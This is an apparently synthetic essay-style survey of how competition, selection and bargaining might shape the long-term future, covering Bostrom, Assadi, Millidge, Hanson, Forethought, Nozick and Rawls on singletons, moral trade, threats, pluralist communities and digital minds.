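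In one of Bostrom's scenarios, people become emulations, and engineers learn to separate the parts of an emulated mind and connect them to parts of others. Someone rents an arithmetic module to do her accounts, and later rents others to handle language and make her decisions. People who still do everything themselves gradually lose out to more efficient rivals. Eventually there might be no complete minds left, and it's possible that none of the modules would be conscious. Such a society could be very rich and clever but have nobody in it to benefit. Bostrom concedes that modules might work well only with others tailored to fit them, in which case human-like minds could remain efficient, but he sees no strong reason to count on it.

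In his other scenario, the workers stay conscious but their lives get worse. If endless repetitive work is the most competitive way to live, those who make time for friendship, games or music become rarer.

People today have more leisure than their ancestors did, which is an obvious objection, but Bostrom thinks the extra leisure is temporary. People do not try to have as many descendants as they can (few men donate to sperm banks, for example), and children take years to grow up. Emulations could copy themselves in days or less. If their population doubled every day and the economy doubled every month, average income would fall by 99 per cent within a week.

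Art and humour might survive as displays of ability, like a peacock's tail. Bostrom doubts that we can rely on this, because copied minds would not need to attract mates, and auditors could check their abilities more efficiently. Some displays are also plain waste, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in north-western America competed by destroying their own wealth in public.

### Bostrom's case for a singleton

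Bostrom uses "eudaemonic" for agents that keep consciousness and interests of this kind, and considers two ways to protect them. One is to stop other kinds of agent from appearing. Error-checking could prevent random mutations, but growth, learning and new combinations of modules could still produce agents that cared only about multiplying. Some people alive today would probably choose to become such agents if they could. A society that wanted to rule them out completely would have to forbid almost all experimentation.

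He prefers to change what succeeds. For example, a government could tax outsourcing and subsidise whole minds, so that outsourcing continued only where it was most useful. Even if everyone wanted eudaemonic life to continue, private spending might not be enough, because each person might leave the expense to others, as the valley households would with their flood barrier.

But a local government cannot safely do this alone. If its taxes hold growth to 2 per cent while a neighbour grows by 3, it is in the same position as the poetry-loving communities, and selection now acts among governments. A government that foresaw this might drop the policy long before anyone overtook it. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, which has no outside competitors, could control evolution.

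Bostrom counts a stable alliance of leading powers, or a moral code that enforces itself, as a singleton, so his conclusion is less drastic than it sounds. Much of it follows from this definition, since any lasting solution to competition would qualify. The conclusion also assumes that a slower-growing power cannot defend what it has. Bostrom allows that such a power might, but thinks the result would still be a disaster, because its rivals would take nearly everything that nobody yet owned. He does not claim that either scenario is likely, and he warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

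### Assadi's evolutionary future

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives the general problem the more neutral name "evolutionary future", meaning one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future might still be good. The term excludes compromises that satisfy nobody completely and competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections.

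Assadi's main historical example is farming, which feeds more people from the same land than hunting and gathering does. Farmers therefore outnumbered foragers and tended to win when they fought over territory. Over thousands of years, the foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than foragers. Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi points out that nobody made this mistake, because no one could choose for everybody.

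Assadi describes two ways competition could shape the distant future. First, technology might stop changing, so the practices that were advantageous at that point would stay advantageous indefinitely. Second, competition might change what the competitors want, so if they later gained the power to choose a future together, they would choose it based on those changed values.

Societies today seem to have plenty of free choice. Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, for instance, though Assadi thinks this makes them less competitive. He suggests two reasons this freedom may not last. First, most people now live well above subsistence, but income per person must eventually stop growing if fixed resources can yield only so much wealth. Second, technology has been changing too fast for competition to eliminate institutions that do badly at any one stage. If change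 slowed, weaker institutions might disappear sooner than they now seem likely to.

### Three ways to avoid it

Assadi thinks a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or a strong defensive advantage could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government would have to last, because one that broke up after a million years would have shaped only a small part of the time that Earth can support life.

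Coordination sometimes works without a government. In the 1970s, the licensed fishers of Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along by one spot each day. They enforced the system themselves. States have more trouble because they hide information from each other and cannot easily commit to future actions. Assadi mentions the idea of rivals jointly building machines to enforce a treaty. As a reason for caution, Assadi also mentions a 2015 programming contest in which entrants had to write code that seemed to verify nuclear warheads honestly but secretly did not. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a genuine warhead.

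A group with a strong defensive advantage can ignore its competitors and still survive. The Andaman Islanders kept a foraging way of life partly because, for thousands of years, farmers had no ships that could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will similarly put groups of galaxies beyond one another's reach. A patient group might compete ruthlessly until it was safe and only then start living by its values. This plan depends on the group's values surviving the ruthless period, and Assadi's own point that competition alters values makes that doubtful.

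Whether defence would have the advantage in space before then is also uncertain. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance at about 80 per cent, while Carlsmith is struck by how confident people are that it would. A defensive advantage would protect only what each group already held, so it would not stop a race for unclaimed territory.

If an evolutionary future is certain when all three safeguards are missing, its probability is at least

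P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given that) × P(no defensive advantage, given both)

Someone who thinks each safeguard has an even chance of existing if the earlier ones fail gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. To get below 1 per cent with equal odds at each step, she would have to give each safeguard about a 79 per cent chance. Assadi uses the formula to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility, and offers no estimate of his own. These probabilities assume that humanity doesn't go extinct first. The formula also fails if competition would lead to a future that people would have chosen anyway.

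### Whether competition favours recognisable values

The AI researcher Beren Millidge defended a version of that possibility in a December 2025 talk about a world of many competing AI systems. He began with plankton. They compete fiercely in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, but no single best type has replaced the rest. When one type becomes common, others gain by specialising against it. This limits its success, so intense competition can maintain variety.

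Millidge's argument about values starts from the claim that competition rewards cooperation, because individuals who form a group can usually defeat individuals who fight alone. But a group falls apart if its members can take the benefits without contributing, so successful groups need ways to detect and punish cheats. Millidge thinks affection evolved because it helps animals cooperate, and anger and envy evolved because they lead animals to punish cheats. Human societies then developed and taught abstract values such as honour, justice and duty, which encourage cooperation on a larger scale. AI systems in a comparable situation might develop something similar.

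He lists several conditions for this to happen:

- The competitors have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them.
- They can gain from working together.
- They remember how others behaved and expect to meet again.
- They can communicate well.
- They are able to cheat, but cannot calculate exactly when it would pay.

The last condition explains why they would have values at all. A rule such as "do not steal" saves people from working out the consequences of every theft. An agent with enough computing power could work them out each time, and might cooperate for centuries without caring about honesty. Millidge acknowledges that AI systems may not meet this condition and others. Some may be far more powerful than the rest. If AI systems can read one another's thoughts, cheating may become impossible, and values that exist to prevent it may disappear.

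Critics reply that human values are more arbitrary than this. Evolution could have made a tool-using social animal cooperate in many ways, and the resulting instincts could have differed from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. Competition may favour some form of cooperation without favouring friendship as humans know it. Companies, for example, have reputations and keep agreements, but few people would want a world of only companies.

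A related reply is that useful allies are not the same as friends. An agent that cooperates for its own benefit will stop when it no longer benefits, whereas a friend may stay loyal at some loss to itself. Cooperation can also be narrow, as it is among humans, who have built large systems of mutual help for themselves while treating many weaker animals very badly. Millidge's mechanism gives a good reason to expect alliances and rules in a competitive world, but much less reason to expect the alliances to include humans, or anyone too weak to be useful.

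### Hanson's defence of competition

Robin Hanson worries more about what would happen if competition stopped. He thinks cultures drift, and that rivalry has been the main thing that corrects them. If the whole world adopted a custom that made each generation a quarter smaller than the last, a population of 8 billion would fall to about 25 million after 20 generations. If there were instead ten separate cultures and one rejected the custom, its descendants could replace the others.

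*Dangers of Competent Governance* suggests that weak government may have been a big reason there was so much competition, which helped cultures adapt. Better government would let a place manage with less competition, so it could become more dysfunctional before anything stopped it. Places that used their new powers for adaptive goals could improve quickly, while places with the wrong goals would decline faster. Hanson expects this variety to be useful in the long run, though the transition might be painful.

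A single world government would remove the variety. Hanson has long feared that such a government might decay, destroy its own civilisation or forbid the settlement of space. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he adds the fear that it might govern competently. He favours futarchy, a system in which voters choose goals and betting markets identify the policies most likely to achieve them. A world futarchy that aimed to preserve itself and please its residents might suppress every rival while humanity, though comfortable, shrank towards extinction. He thinks a large futarchy with a better long-term goal might instead prevent a collapse. *A Brief Chat on World Government* argues that an organisation without rivals deteriorates until it can only just survive, and that two simultaneous crises may then destroy it.

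Hanson acknowledges that this kind of competition has so far worked through "mass death and fragmentation", and he is looking for gentler ways to produce adaptation. His argument shows only that surviving cultures will be good at surviving. Bostrom could accept this and answer that a culture without music or consciousness might survive best. Hanson's case is strongest against a uniform world with no way to detect its mistakes. It is weaker against an authority that bans a few dangerous kinds of competition and leaves cultures free to differ, although that authority would still have no rival to replace it.

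### A direction of change and a goal

The conduct of the two blocs shows no aim that belongs to the pair, though an observer might conclude that such a world wants weapons or growth, since it keeps producing them. If reliable inspectors arrived, both blocs would cut their spending to 2 per cent, whereas a single agent that wanted weapons would have sent the inspectors away. The blocs do share an attitude, since each would like both to spend less and may know that the other would too.

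Selection differs from a goal because future consequences do not affect it. Suppose the community that grows by 3 per cent a year uses a farming method that will ruin its soil after a thousand years. A single agent that wanted the world to be rich would abandon the method before the soil was ruined. Under selection, the community would hold 99 per cent of the wealth before its harvests failed. A member of the community might foresee the problem, but the foresight would belong to her, not to the selection process.

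Competition can also lack a fixed direction. Carlsmith notes that there may be no single scale of competitiveness, because A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively found this pattern in 1996 among male side-blotched lizards in California. Orange-throated males take territory from blue-throated males, yellow-throated males sneak past orange-throated males to mate, and blue-throated males successfully guard their mates against yellow-throated males. Each type can beat another, as with the councillors' projects, so each becomes common in turn. An observer might see a clear trend over two years that would reverse within ten.

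The case for a real goal is stronger where competition gets around obstacles. If a government bans one profitable practice, firms look for others, and money flows to those that find them. Carlsmith mentions the philosopher Nick Land's view that capitalism already has the purpose of pursuing power. Treating a whole economy as if it had this purpose may predict a good deal, but the firms' own search for profit explains the same behaviour. It also explains cases where the economy becomes less powerful, as when rival firms exhaust a fishery they all depend on.

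Over a long enough time, the direction might become a goal of the members. If groups that valued growth for its own sake kept replacing those that did not, every survivor might want growth. They would still not form one agent, because each would want its own growth and would be willing to take the others' land to get it.

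## Lasting agreement among different values

Groups that all want growth will compete for the same land, but groups that want different things can sometimes all get most of what they want. If they reach consonance, they might all agree to live apart, to follow common rules that they support for different reasons, or to trade concessions. These arrangements would be unnecessary if people came to hold the same values, as Heylighen expected would happen with basic values.

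### Whether people will come to agree

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) asks how likely people are to converge on the right values after AI has made them far richer and better informed. It starts from the claim that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so small moral differences could matter enormously. To reach such a future through agreement, most people with power would need to have an accurate view of what is good and want to act on it, which Forethought thinks is unlikely.

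People already agree widely about the value of health, wealth and freedom. But these help with almost any goal, so the agreement may end once everyone has plenty of them. Someone who thinks a good life consists only of pleasure would want to cure malaria, and so would someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants. But if they could design new minds, the first might create beings in unchanging bliss who want almost nothing, and the second would see little good in them. Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk, in which a small difference in direction matters more the further people go. Two people who set off from the same spot in directions 10 degrees apart are less than two metres apart after ten metres, but 17 miles apart after a hundred miles.

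Past moral progress offers limited reassurance, partly because we judge it by the values it produced and partly because many of the groups that gained rights did so by protesting and organising. Chickens cannot do this, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Digital minds designed never to complain could not do it either.

AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but many people may only want help with the goals they already have. Someone choosing a birthday present for her partner might still buy it even if she suspects that endless reflection would lead her to spend the money differently. Greater wealth may not make people much more generous either. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and give away about $50 billion a year.

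Forethought's main argument is a dilemma. If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, they may be so alien that people who learned them would not want to act on them. If there are no such truths, people who reflect on their values have no reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who both want to maximise pleasure could disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of brain to build. This is a strong argument against exact agreement, but exact agreement matters only if the target is as narrow as Forethought supposes, and people can live together peacefully while agreeing on much less.

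### Living apart with a right to leave

Robert Nozick found it incredible that one kind of society could be best for everyone. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined that anyone could create a world by thinking of it, and that its inhabitants could create other worlds and move to them. Creating or leaving a world takes no money or effort. Thousand Nations' *Robert Nozick’s Framework for Utopia* (2009) explains that a world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another lasting world where they would rather live.

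Nozick argued that the freedom to leave would protect people from exploitation. Suppose a doctor adds 10 to the welfare of the other people in her world, and they give her 6 in return. Another world can gain by offering her 7, and the bidding will stop only near 10. But in real life, leaving might lower her welfare by 3 because she would lose her friends and have to learn a new language. Her community can then keep her by giving her just over 7. The right to leave therefore protects people less when they have strong ties to a place.

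Nozick proposed a framework that keeps the peace among voluntary communities and protects everyone's freedom to join or leave them. A community could make its rules as strict as its members would accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Nozick noted in 1978 that about 6 per cent of Israeli adults had chosen to live in a kibbutz, a community that shares its property. He suspected that socialists are tempted to impose socialism because they sense that few people would volunteer. The kibbutzim are good evidence that a minority can live by its own values in a society that mostly rejects them, but weaker evidence about what other Israelis would have chosen if they had grown up in a kibbutz.

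The framework also lets people learn what suits them. Nozick asked his readers to picture cavemen trying to design the best society for all time. According to Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), the focus is on process rather than any particular end state.

Living apart works best if communities don't mind what happens elsewhere. But a town will mind if its river carries another town's waste, and someone who thinks killing animals is as bad as murder will still object when it happens somewhere else.

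### The same rules for different reasons

John Rawls proposed that people who disagree about religion and morality might still support the same basic rules of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own views. He called this an overlapping consensus. One person might support religious freedom because she thinks forced faith is worthless, and another because he thinks people should run their own lives. Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, which *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes as an instrumental agreement. Rawls's example was toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both thought rulers should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so either side would have stopped tolerating the other once it was strong enough.

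Suppose that each side in a religious conflict values victory at 50, defeat at −50 and fighting at −20. If the sides are equally strong, each expects a war to leave it 20 worse off, so they keep the peace. If one side's chance of winning rises to 80 per cent, it expects to gain 40 − 10 − 20 = 10, and it attacks. The truce lasts only while neither side's chance exceeds 70 per cent. But suppose the stronger side comes to believe that forcing people to convert is a sin, and counts this as a loss of 40. Even a war it was certain to win would then leave it worse off, since 50 − 20 − 40 = −10.

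Rawls hoped that people who at first only put up with toleration would come to value it. People's convictions can change after their conduct does. Forethought mentions that the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the United States government, and that most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. This is a reason to hope that truces can turn into sincere agreement, but it also means that a sincere consensus may have begun as coercion.

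Agreement on rules can also hide disagreement about what they mean. The philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that the people UNESCO consulted on human rights in 1947 could agree on a list as long as nobody asked them why. The next year the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with no votes against and eight abstentions. People who support the declaration's right to life, in the same words, still disagree about abortion and the death penalty. When a rule needs interpreting, people go back to their reasons for it, so an overlapping consensus also needs a dispute procedure that people will respect even when they lose.

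### Trading between moral views

Some disagreements allow both sides to gain. Ord uses the term "moral trade" for trade made possible by the parties' different moral views. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to help poor people but does not think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Each makes what they consider a small sacrifice for a large benefit. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, also treats moral differences as a source of gains, though most people see them as an obstacle.

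People can trade even if they are on opposite sides of an issue. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. If the campaigns would cancel each other out, both prefer to send the whole $2,000 to Oxfam. The trade can work even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. In each person's view, the two donations together would then do as much good as $500 for their own side. Each should accept the deal if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

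Such trades are rare, and Ord thinks lack of trust is the main obstacle. Victoria has to trust that Paul isn't secretly eating meat. If they don't know each other well, they can deposit money that they would lose by cheating. She also has to trust that he would not have given up meat anyway, and no contract can guarantee this, since even Paul may not know. Ord adds that a trade can make things worse by the standards of people outside it, though he thinks this is unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views trade.

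Forethought describes a possible trade on a much larger scale. Most people might want a good and fairly familiar kind of society, while a minority of total utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, wherever it is. The majority could have the Milky Way and the utilitarians all the other reachable galaxies.

Suppose there are 1,000 equal galaxies. The majority gives 99 of a possible 100 points to what happens in the Milky Way and 1 to the other 999 together. The utilitarians value every galaxy equally. The majority has 90 per cent of the power, so without a deal it would control 90 per cent of each galaxy.

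| Division | Value to the majority | Value to the utilitarians |
|---|---|---|
| Every galaxy split 90 to 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Milky Way to the majority, the rest to the utilitarians | 99 | 99.9 |

Each group gets at least 99 per cent of the most it could get. This division is also Nash's bargaining solution, because no other gives a larger product of the two gains.

The deal works because the majority wants little from distant galaxies. If both groups valued every galaxy equally and saw no value in each other's projects, one group could gain only what the other lost. Forethought worries that this situation may become more common as people grow richer. Someone who has satisfied her limited wants may spend the rest of her wealth on an unlimited one, such as owning more galaxies or building more shrines to herself.

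Sometimes the same resources can serve two views. Suppose one group values only bliss, another values only wisdom, and each controls half the galaxies. Suppose also that a society of wise and blissful people would achieve 80 per cent of what either group could get by devoting the same resources to its own value. Filling every galaxy with such societies would then give each group 80 per cent of what it could get by controlling them all, instead of 50 per cent. People with similar views may have less to offer each other. Two people who value worship above all, but worship different gods, may have no such compromise, whereas either could probably make a deal with an environmentalist.

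Forethought considers trade a more realistic route to a very good future than general agreement. William MacAskill, who works there, used to think the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1 per cent of what it might be. He now estimates between 5 and 10 per cent because of the possibilities of convergence and trade. But trade can't help views that nobody with power holds, and a majority can vote to ban what a minority would have traded for.

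### Threats

The ability to bargain also makes threats possible. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't care about them. She could threaten to mistreat many animals unless he pays her. Forethought points out that Bob would probably have preferred a world without Alice whether he pays or refuses, which is not true of an ordinary trade. If carrying out the threat would leave Alice 1 unit worse off and do 50 units of harm by Bob's standards, he has a reason to pay up to 50. Because Alice would lose by carrying it out, the threat works only if Bob believes she has bound herself to do it. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts possible. The same technology could make threats more believable.

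Carrying out threats could destroy more value than trade creates. Suppose 1 per cent of all resources go into carrying out threats, and on some moral view each unit of harm cancels out 100 units of good. Even if the other 99 per cent of resources produce only good, the total is 99 − 100 = −1. Forethought therefore warns that a future with both trade and threats could be worse than extinction. People with good values may also be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples.

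Bob could commit never to pay. If Alice knew this in advance, she would gain nothing by threatening him, but if she had already committed to carrying out her threat, the animals would suffer. Tobias Baumann suggested in 2018 that an AI system could protect itself by adopting an extra goal, such as preventing anyone from making platinum spheres of an exact size. Blackmailers would then threaten to make spheres, and nobody would suffer if they did. For this to work, threats about spheres must be at least as profitable as threats about real harm.

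A law against threats would have to distinguish them from offers. Ord notes that a man who sees no harm in eating meat might start eating it hoping others would pay him to stop. Whether he is offering a trade or making a threat depends on what he would have eaten otherwise. Forethought is not sure that every side would accept and keep a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

### Making self-interest serve the whole

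Terms that everyone accepts can still fail if people gain by breaking them. Stewart (2017), in *Evolutionary Possibilities*, asks how to constrain a society so that people who pursue only their own interests also advance its goals. He requires "consequence-capture", meaning that everyone receives enough of the benefits and harms they cause. He thinks cells in a body meet this condition and citizens of modern states do not.

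Exchanging favours can support simple cooperation, but free riders, who take benefits and give nothing back, may undermine it. Stewart argues that complex cooperation needs a "manager", a set of adaptable constraints that suppress free riders and support useful members. A government can provide these constraints through taxes and laws. Norms that everyone learns in childhood can also provide them, as in early tribes, though those tribes often treated people with new ideas as free riders.

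Managers must also bear the consequences of their own actions. Stewart thinks strong competition would eliminate badly managed societies, but there are fewer than 200 sovereign states, and they compete too weakly for this to happen. Elections are a poor substitute because voters choose between a few policy packages every three or four years, and wealthy interests influence governments in between.

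He proposes a "vertical market", in which entrepreneurs sell laws and public services to the groups that would benefit from them. Suppose a flood-warning system costs 900 to build and is worth 20 to each of the 100 households in the valley that needed a flood barrier. No household would buy it alone. An entrepreneur offers it to all of them for 1,200, and they vote to accept, so each must pay 12. Every household gains 8 and the entrepreneur makes 300. The household on the hill neither votes nor pays. If a project harmed outsiders, the rules could require the seller to reach an agreement with them.

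This seems promising if people agree about what counts as a benefit. But if half the valley wants a dam and the other half wants a wild river, someone has to decide whether the dam's builder deserves a reward or a penalty. Stewart takes the society's goals as given, and a vote on several designs could still produce a cycle. His constraints could help hold people to agreed terms, but would not show which terms people with different values should accept. He also concedes that vertical markets inside each country would not stop countries from harming one another, and concludes that global governance is essential.

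### Open and closed cultures

A world of many cultures will last only if those cultures survive. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) sorts possible futures by two properties. Cultural integrity is how well cultures keep their identity as newcomers arrive and generations pass. Permeability is how easily people and ideas can cross the boundaries between cultures.

| | Low permeability | High permeability |
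|---|---|---|
| High integrity | "meta-dystopian enclosure": sealed cultures that nobody can leave | "meta-utopian uplift": lasting variety with freedom to move |
| Low integrity | "cultural collapse": isolated cultures that lose their identity and cannot recover it | "mono-cultural takeover": one culture replaces the rest |

Ramsahoye places today's world between these extremes, with cultures competing for survival and influence. An especially catchy set of ideas could take over without conquest, spreading everywhere without anyone intending it. Ramsahoye also sees a loss in a world where variety lasts forever but bad cultures never improve.

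Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one section of the essay, says the main difficulty is that defences against a takeover can also trap people. Suppose 3 per cent of a community's members leave each year and newcomers add 1 per cent. Ignoring births and deaths, the community will halve in about 34 years. A heavy fee for leaving might reduce departures to 1 per cent and stop the decline, but it would also keep 2 per cent of members there each year against their wishes. Aggarwal thinks a good outcome depends on whether defences can be selective, which he considers an open question.

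The Amish of North America are some evidence that a distinctive culture can survive without forcing its members to stay. They limit their use of modern technology and baptise people only once they are old enough to choose. Most of their young people stay, and the population has been doubling roughly every 20 years. But leaving can be hard, because families may shun those who leave after baptism.

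### Enforcement and unequal growth

Someone has to stop powerful communities from conquering their neighbours or preventing their own members from leaving. Nozick relied on a minimal state that protects people's rights and does little else. In his account, one private protection agency becomes dominant, stops its rivals from using risky methods, and compensates their customers with free or cheap protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this agency would be a monopoly, with no competitors to limit its prices, and that Nozick mentions no constitutional limits on it. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* (2026) argues that his justification of the state fails at every step.

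Communities could also defend the framework together. Among ten equally strong communities, nine can easily restrain the tenth. But if one grows by 3 per cent a year and the rest by 2 per cent, it will be stronger than the other nine combined after about 225 years. If it has kept the terms only as a truce, it can then break them or demand better ones.

Kinder values might gain influence over time. Forethought suggests that people who care about future generations may save more and have more children, so they could gradually come to control more of the world's wealth. But the same would apply to patient people with selfish goals, such as having shrines to themselves, and the most important decisions may come too soon for patience to matter.

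The parties to an agreement can prepare for growth by fixing everyone's share in advance, as in the division of galaxies. Making the agreement unbreakable would protect slow-growing groups, but it would also bind descendants who never agreed to it. If the parties renegotiate every century, they can update the terms as their wishes change, but the strongest party can demand more each time. Giving every party a veto over new terms would protect the weak but favour the existing arrangement.

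### Children and newly created minds

A right to leave means little to someone who has never heard of anywhere else. Nozick accepted that children must somehow learn about the alternatives, although their home communities may want to keep this knowledge from them. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas partly dissented because the court had not considered what all the children wanted. A law requiring schools to teach children about other ways of life would make some communities lose members they would otherwise have kept. Without such a law, the fact that people stay as adults is weaker evidence that they accept their community's terms.

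Digital minds would make this problem harder, because their creators could choose what the minds want. Ramsahoye warns that states could manufacture members whose values already fit and who would therefore never wish to leave. Forethought adds that digital minds might sincerely enjoy kinds of servitude that are still bad. Their acceptance of the terms would then be weak evidence that the terms are good, as it is after successful indoctrination.

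New minds could also upset the balance of power. Suppose two communities have 1,000 voters each, and one replaces a loyal member with 100 copies. It now has a majority. If every community had equal votes instead, a community of ten would count as much as one of a million, and groups could gain votes by splitting. Another rule would divide the original member's vote among her copies. Nobody could then gain votes by copying, but each copy would have only a hundredth of a vote because of how she came to exist. Communities that plan to create many minds will probably prefer different rules from those that don't, so they would be wise to agree on a rule before anyone can make copies.

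### Views that reject toleration

Nozick distinguished "existential" utopians, who want a certain kind of community for themselves, from "missionary" utopians, who hope to persuade everyone to join, and "imperialistic" utopians, who would force everyone to. His framework has room for the first two but must restrain the imperialists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers whether he can justify this without assuming that coercion is wrong. He could reply that nobody knows enough about the best society, so even imperialists have a reason to let people experiment. This could persuade an imperialist who admits that he may be mistaken, but is unlikely to persuade one who believes that God has told him how everyone should live.

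Ramsahoye suggests that even expansionist cultures might accept pluralist terms to avoid war and keep their own territory. They would be in the position of the religious group whose chance of winning is below 70 per cent, so others would have to keep watching them. If spreading a culture by manipulation became much easier than resisting it, Ramsahoye thinks such cultures would have to be excluded or even eliminated. Rawls's rule in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) is more cautious. It allows tolerant people to restrict the freedom of the intolerant only if they sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security is in danger. This seems a better rule, though someone must still judge the danger, and governments often exaggerate it.

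A culture may reject the right to leave. Ramsahoye would allow non-violent intervention against regimes that trap their members. This seems justified, but it puts a person's freedom to leave above a culture's wish to keep her. People who put duty to family or God before individual choice may obey this rule without accepting it by their own standards, so even a broadly accepted order will probably coerce someone.

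### One agent or many

An efficient agreement between groups can look like one agent's plan. In the galaxy example, a single agent that gave each of the utilitarians' points a weight of 1 and each of the majority's points any fixed weight between about 0.001 and 99.9 would choose the same division. An observer who saw only the division could not tell whether it came from one agent or from a deal between two groups.

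The difference would show if the groups' values changed. Suppose the majority came to value the distant galaxies more than the utilitarians do. A single agent that gave both groups equal weight would reassign those galaxies to the majority, but two groups with a contract would leave them where they were unless the utilitarians agreed to sell. The one-agent model would therefore fail the test that Jørgensen and colleagues propose, even though it described the original division perfectly.

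Nozick's framework is even less like a single agent, because it sets no goal for which communities should flourish. Such an order is best described as many agents under shared rules. Its members could still form a collective agent only to defend those rules, if they had a body that detected violations and reliably corrected them. The parties to the Montreal Protocol do something similar for the ozone layer while disagreeing about much else. If no member could defy the body, the order might count as a singleton in Bostrom's sense, although it would leave most questions of value to its members.

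Wentworth and Lorell expect trade to gradually make a committee more like one agent if its members can make binding contracts. Groups with different values might also become more like one agent if they trusted one another's promises and had enough to offer. After many such contracts, an observer might predict the groups' joint behaviour well by treating them as one agent, even if no group had changed its view of what is good.
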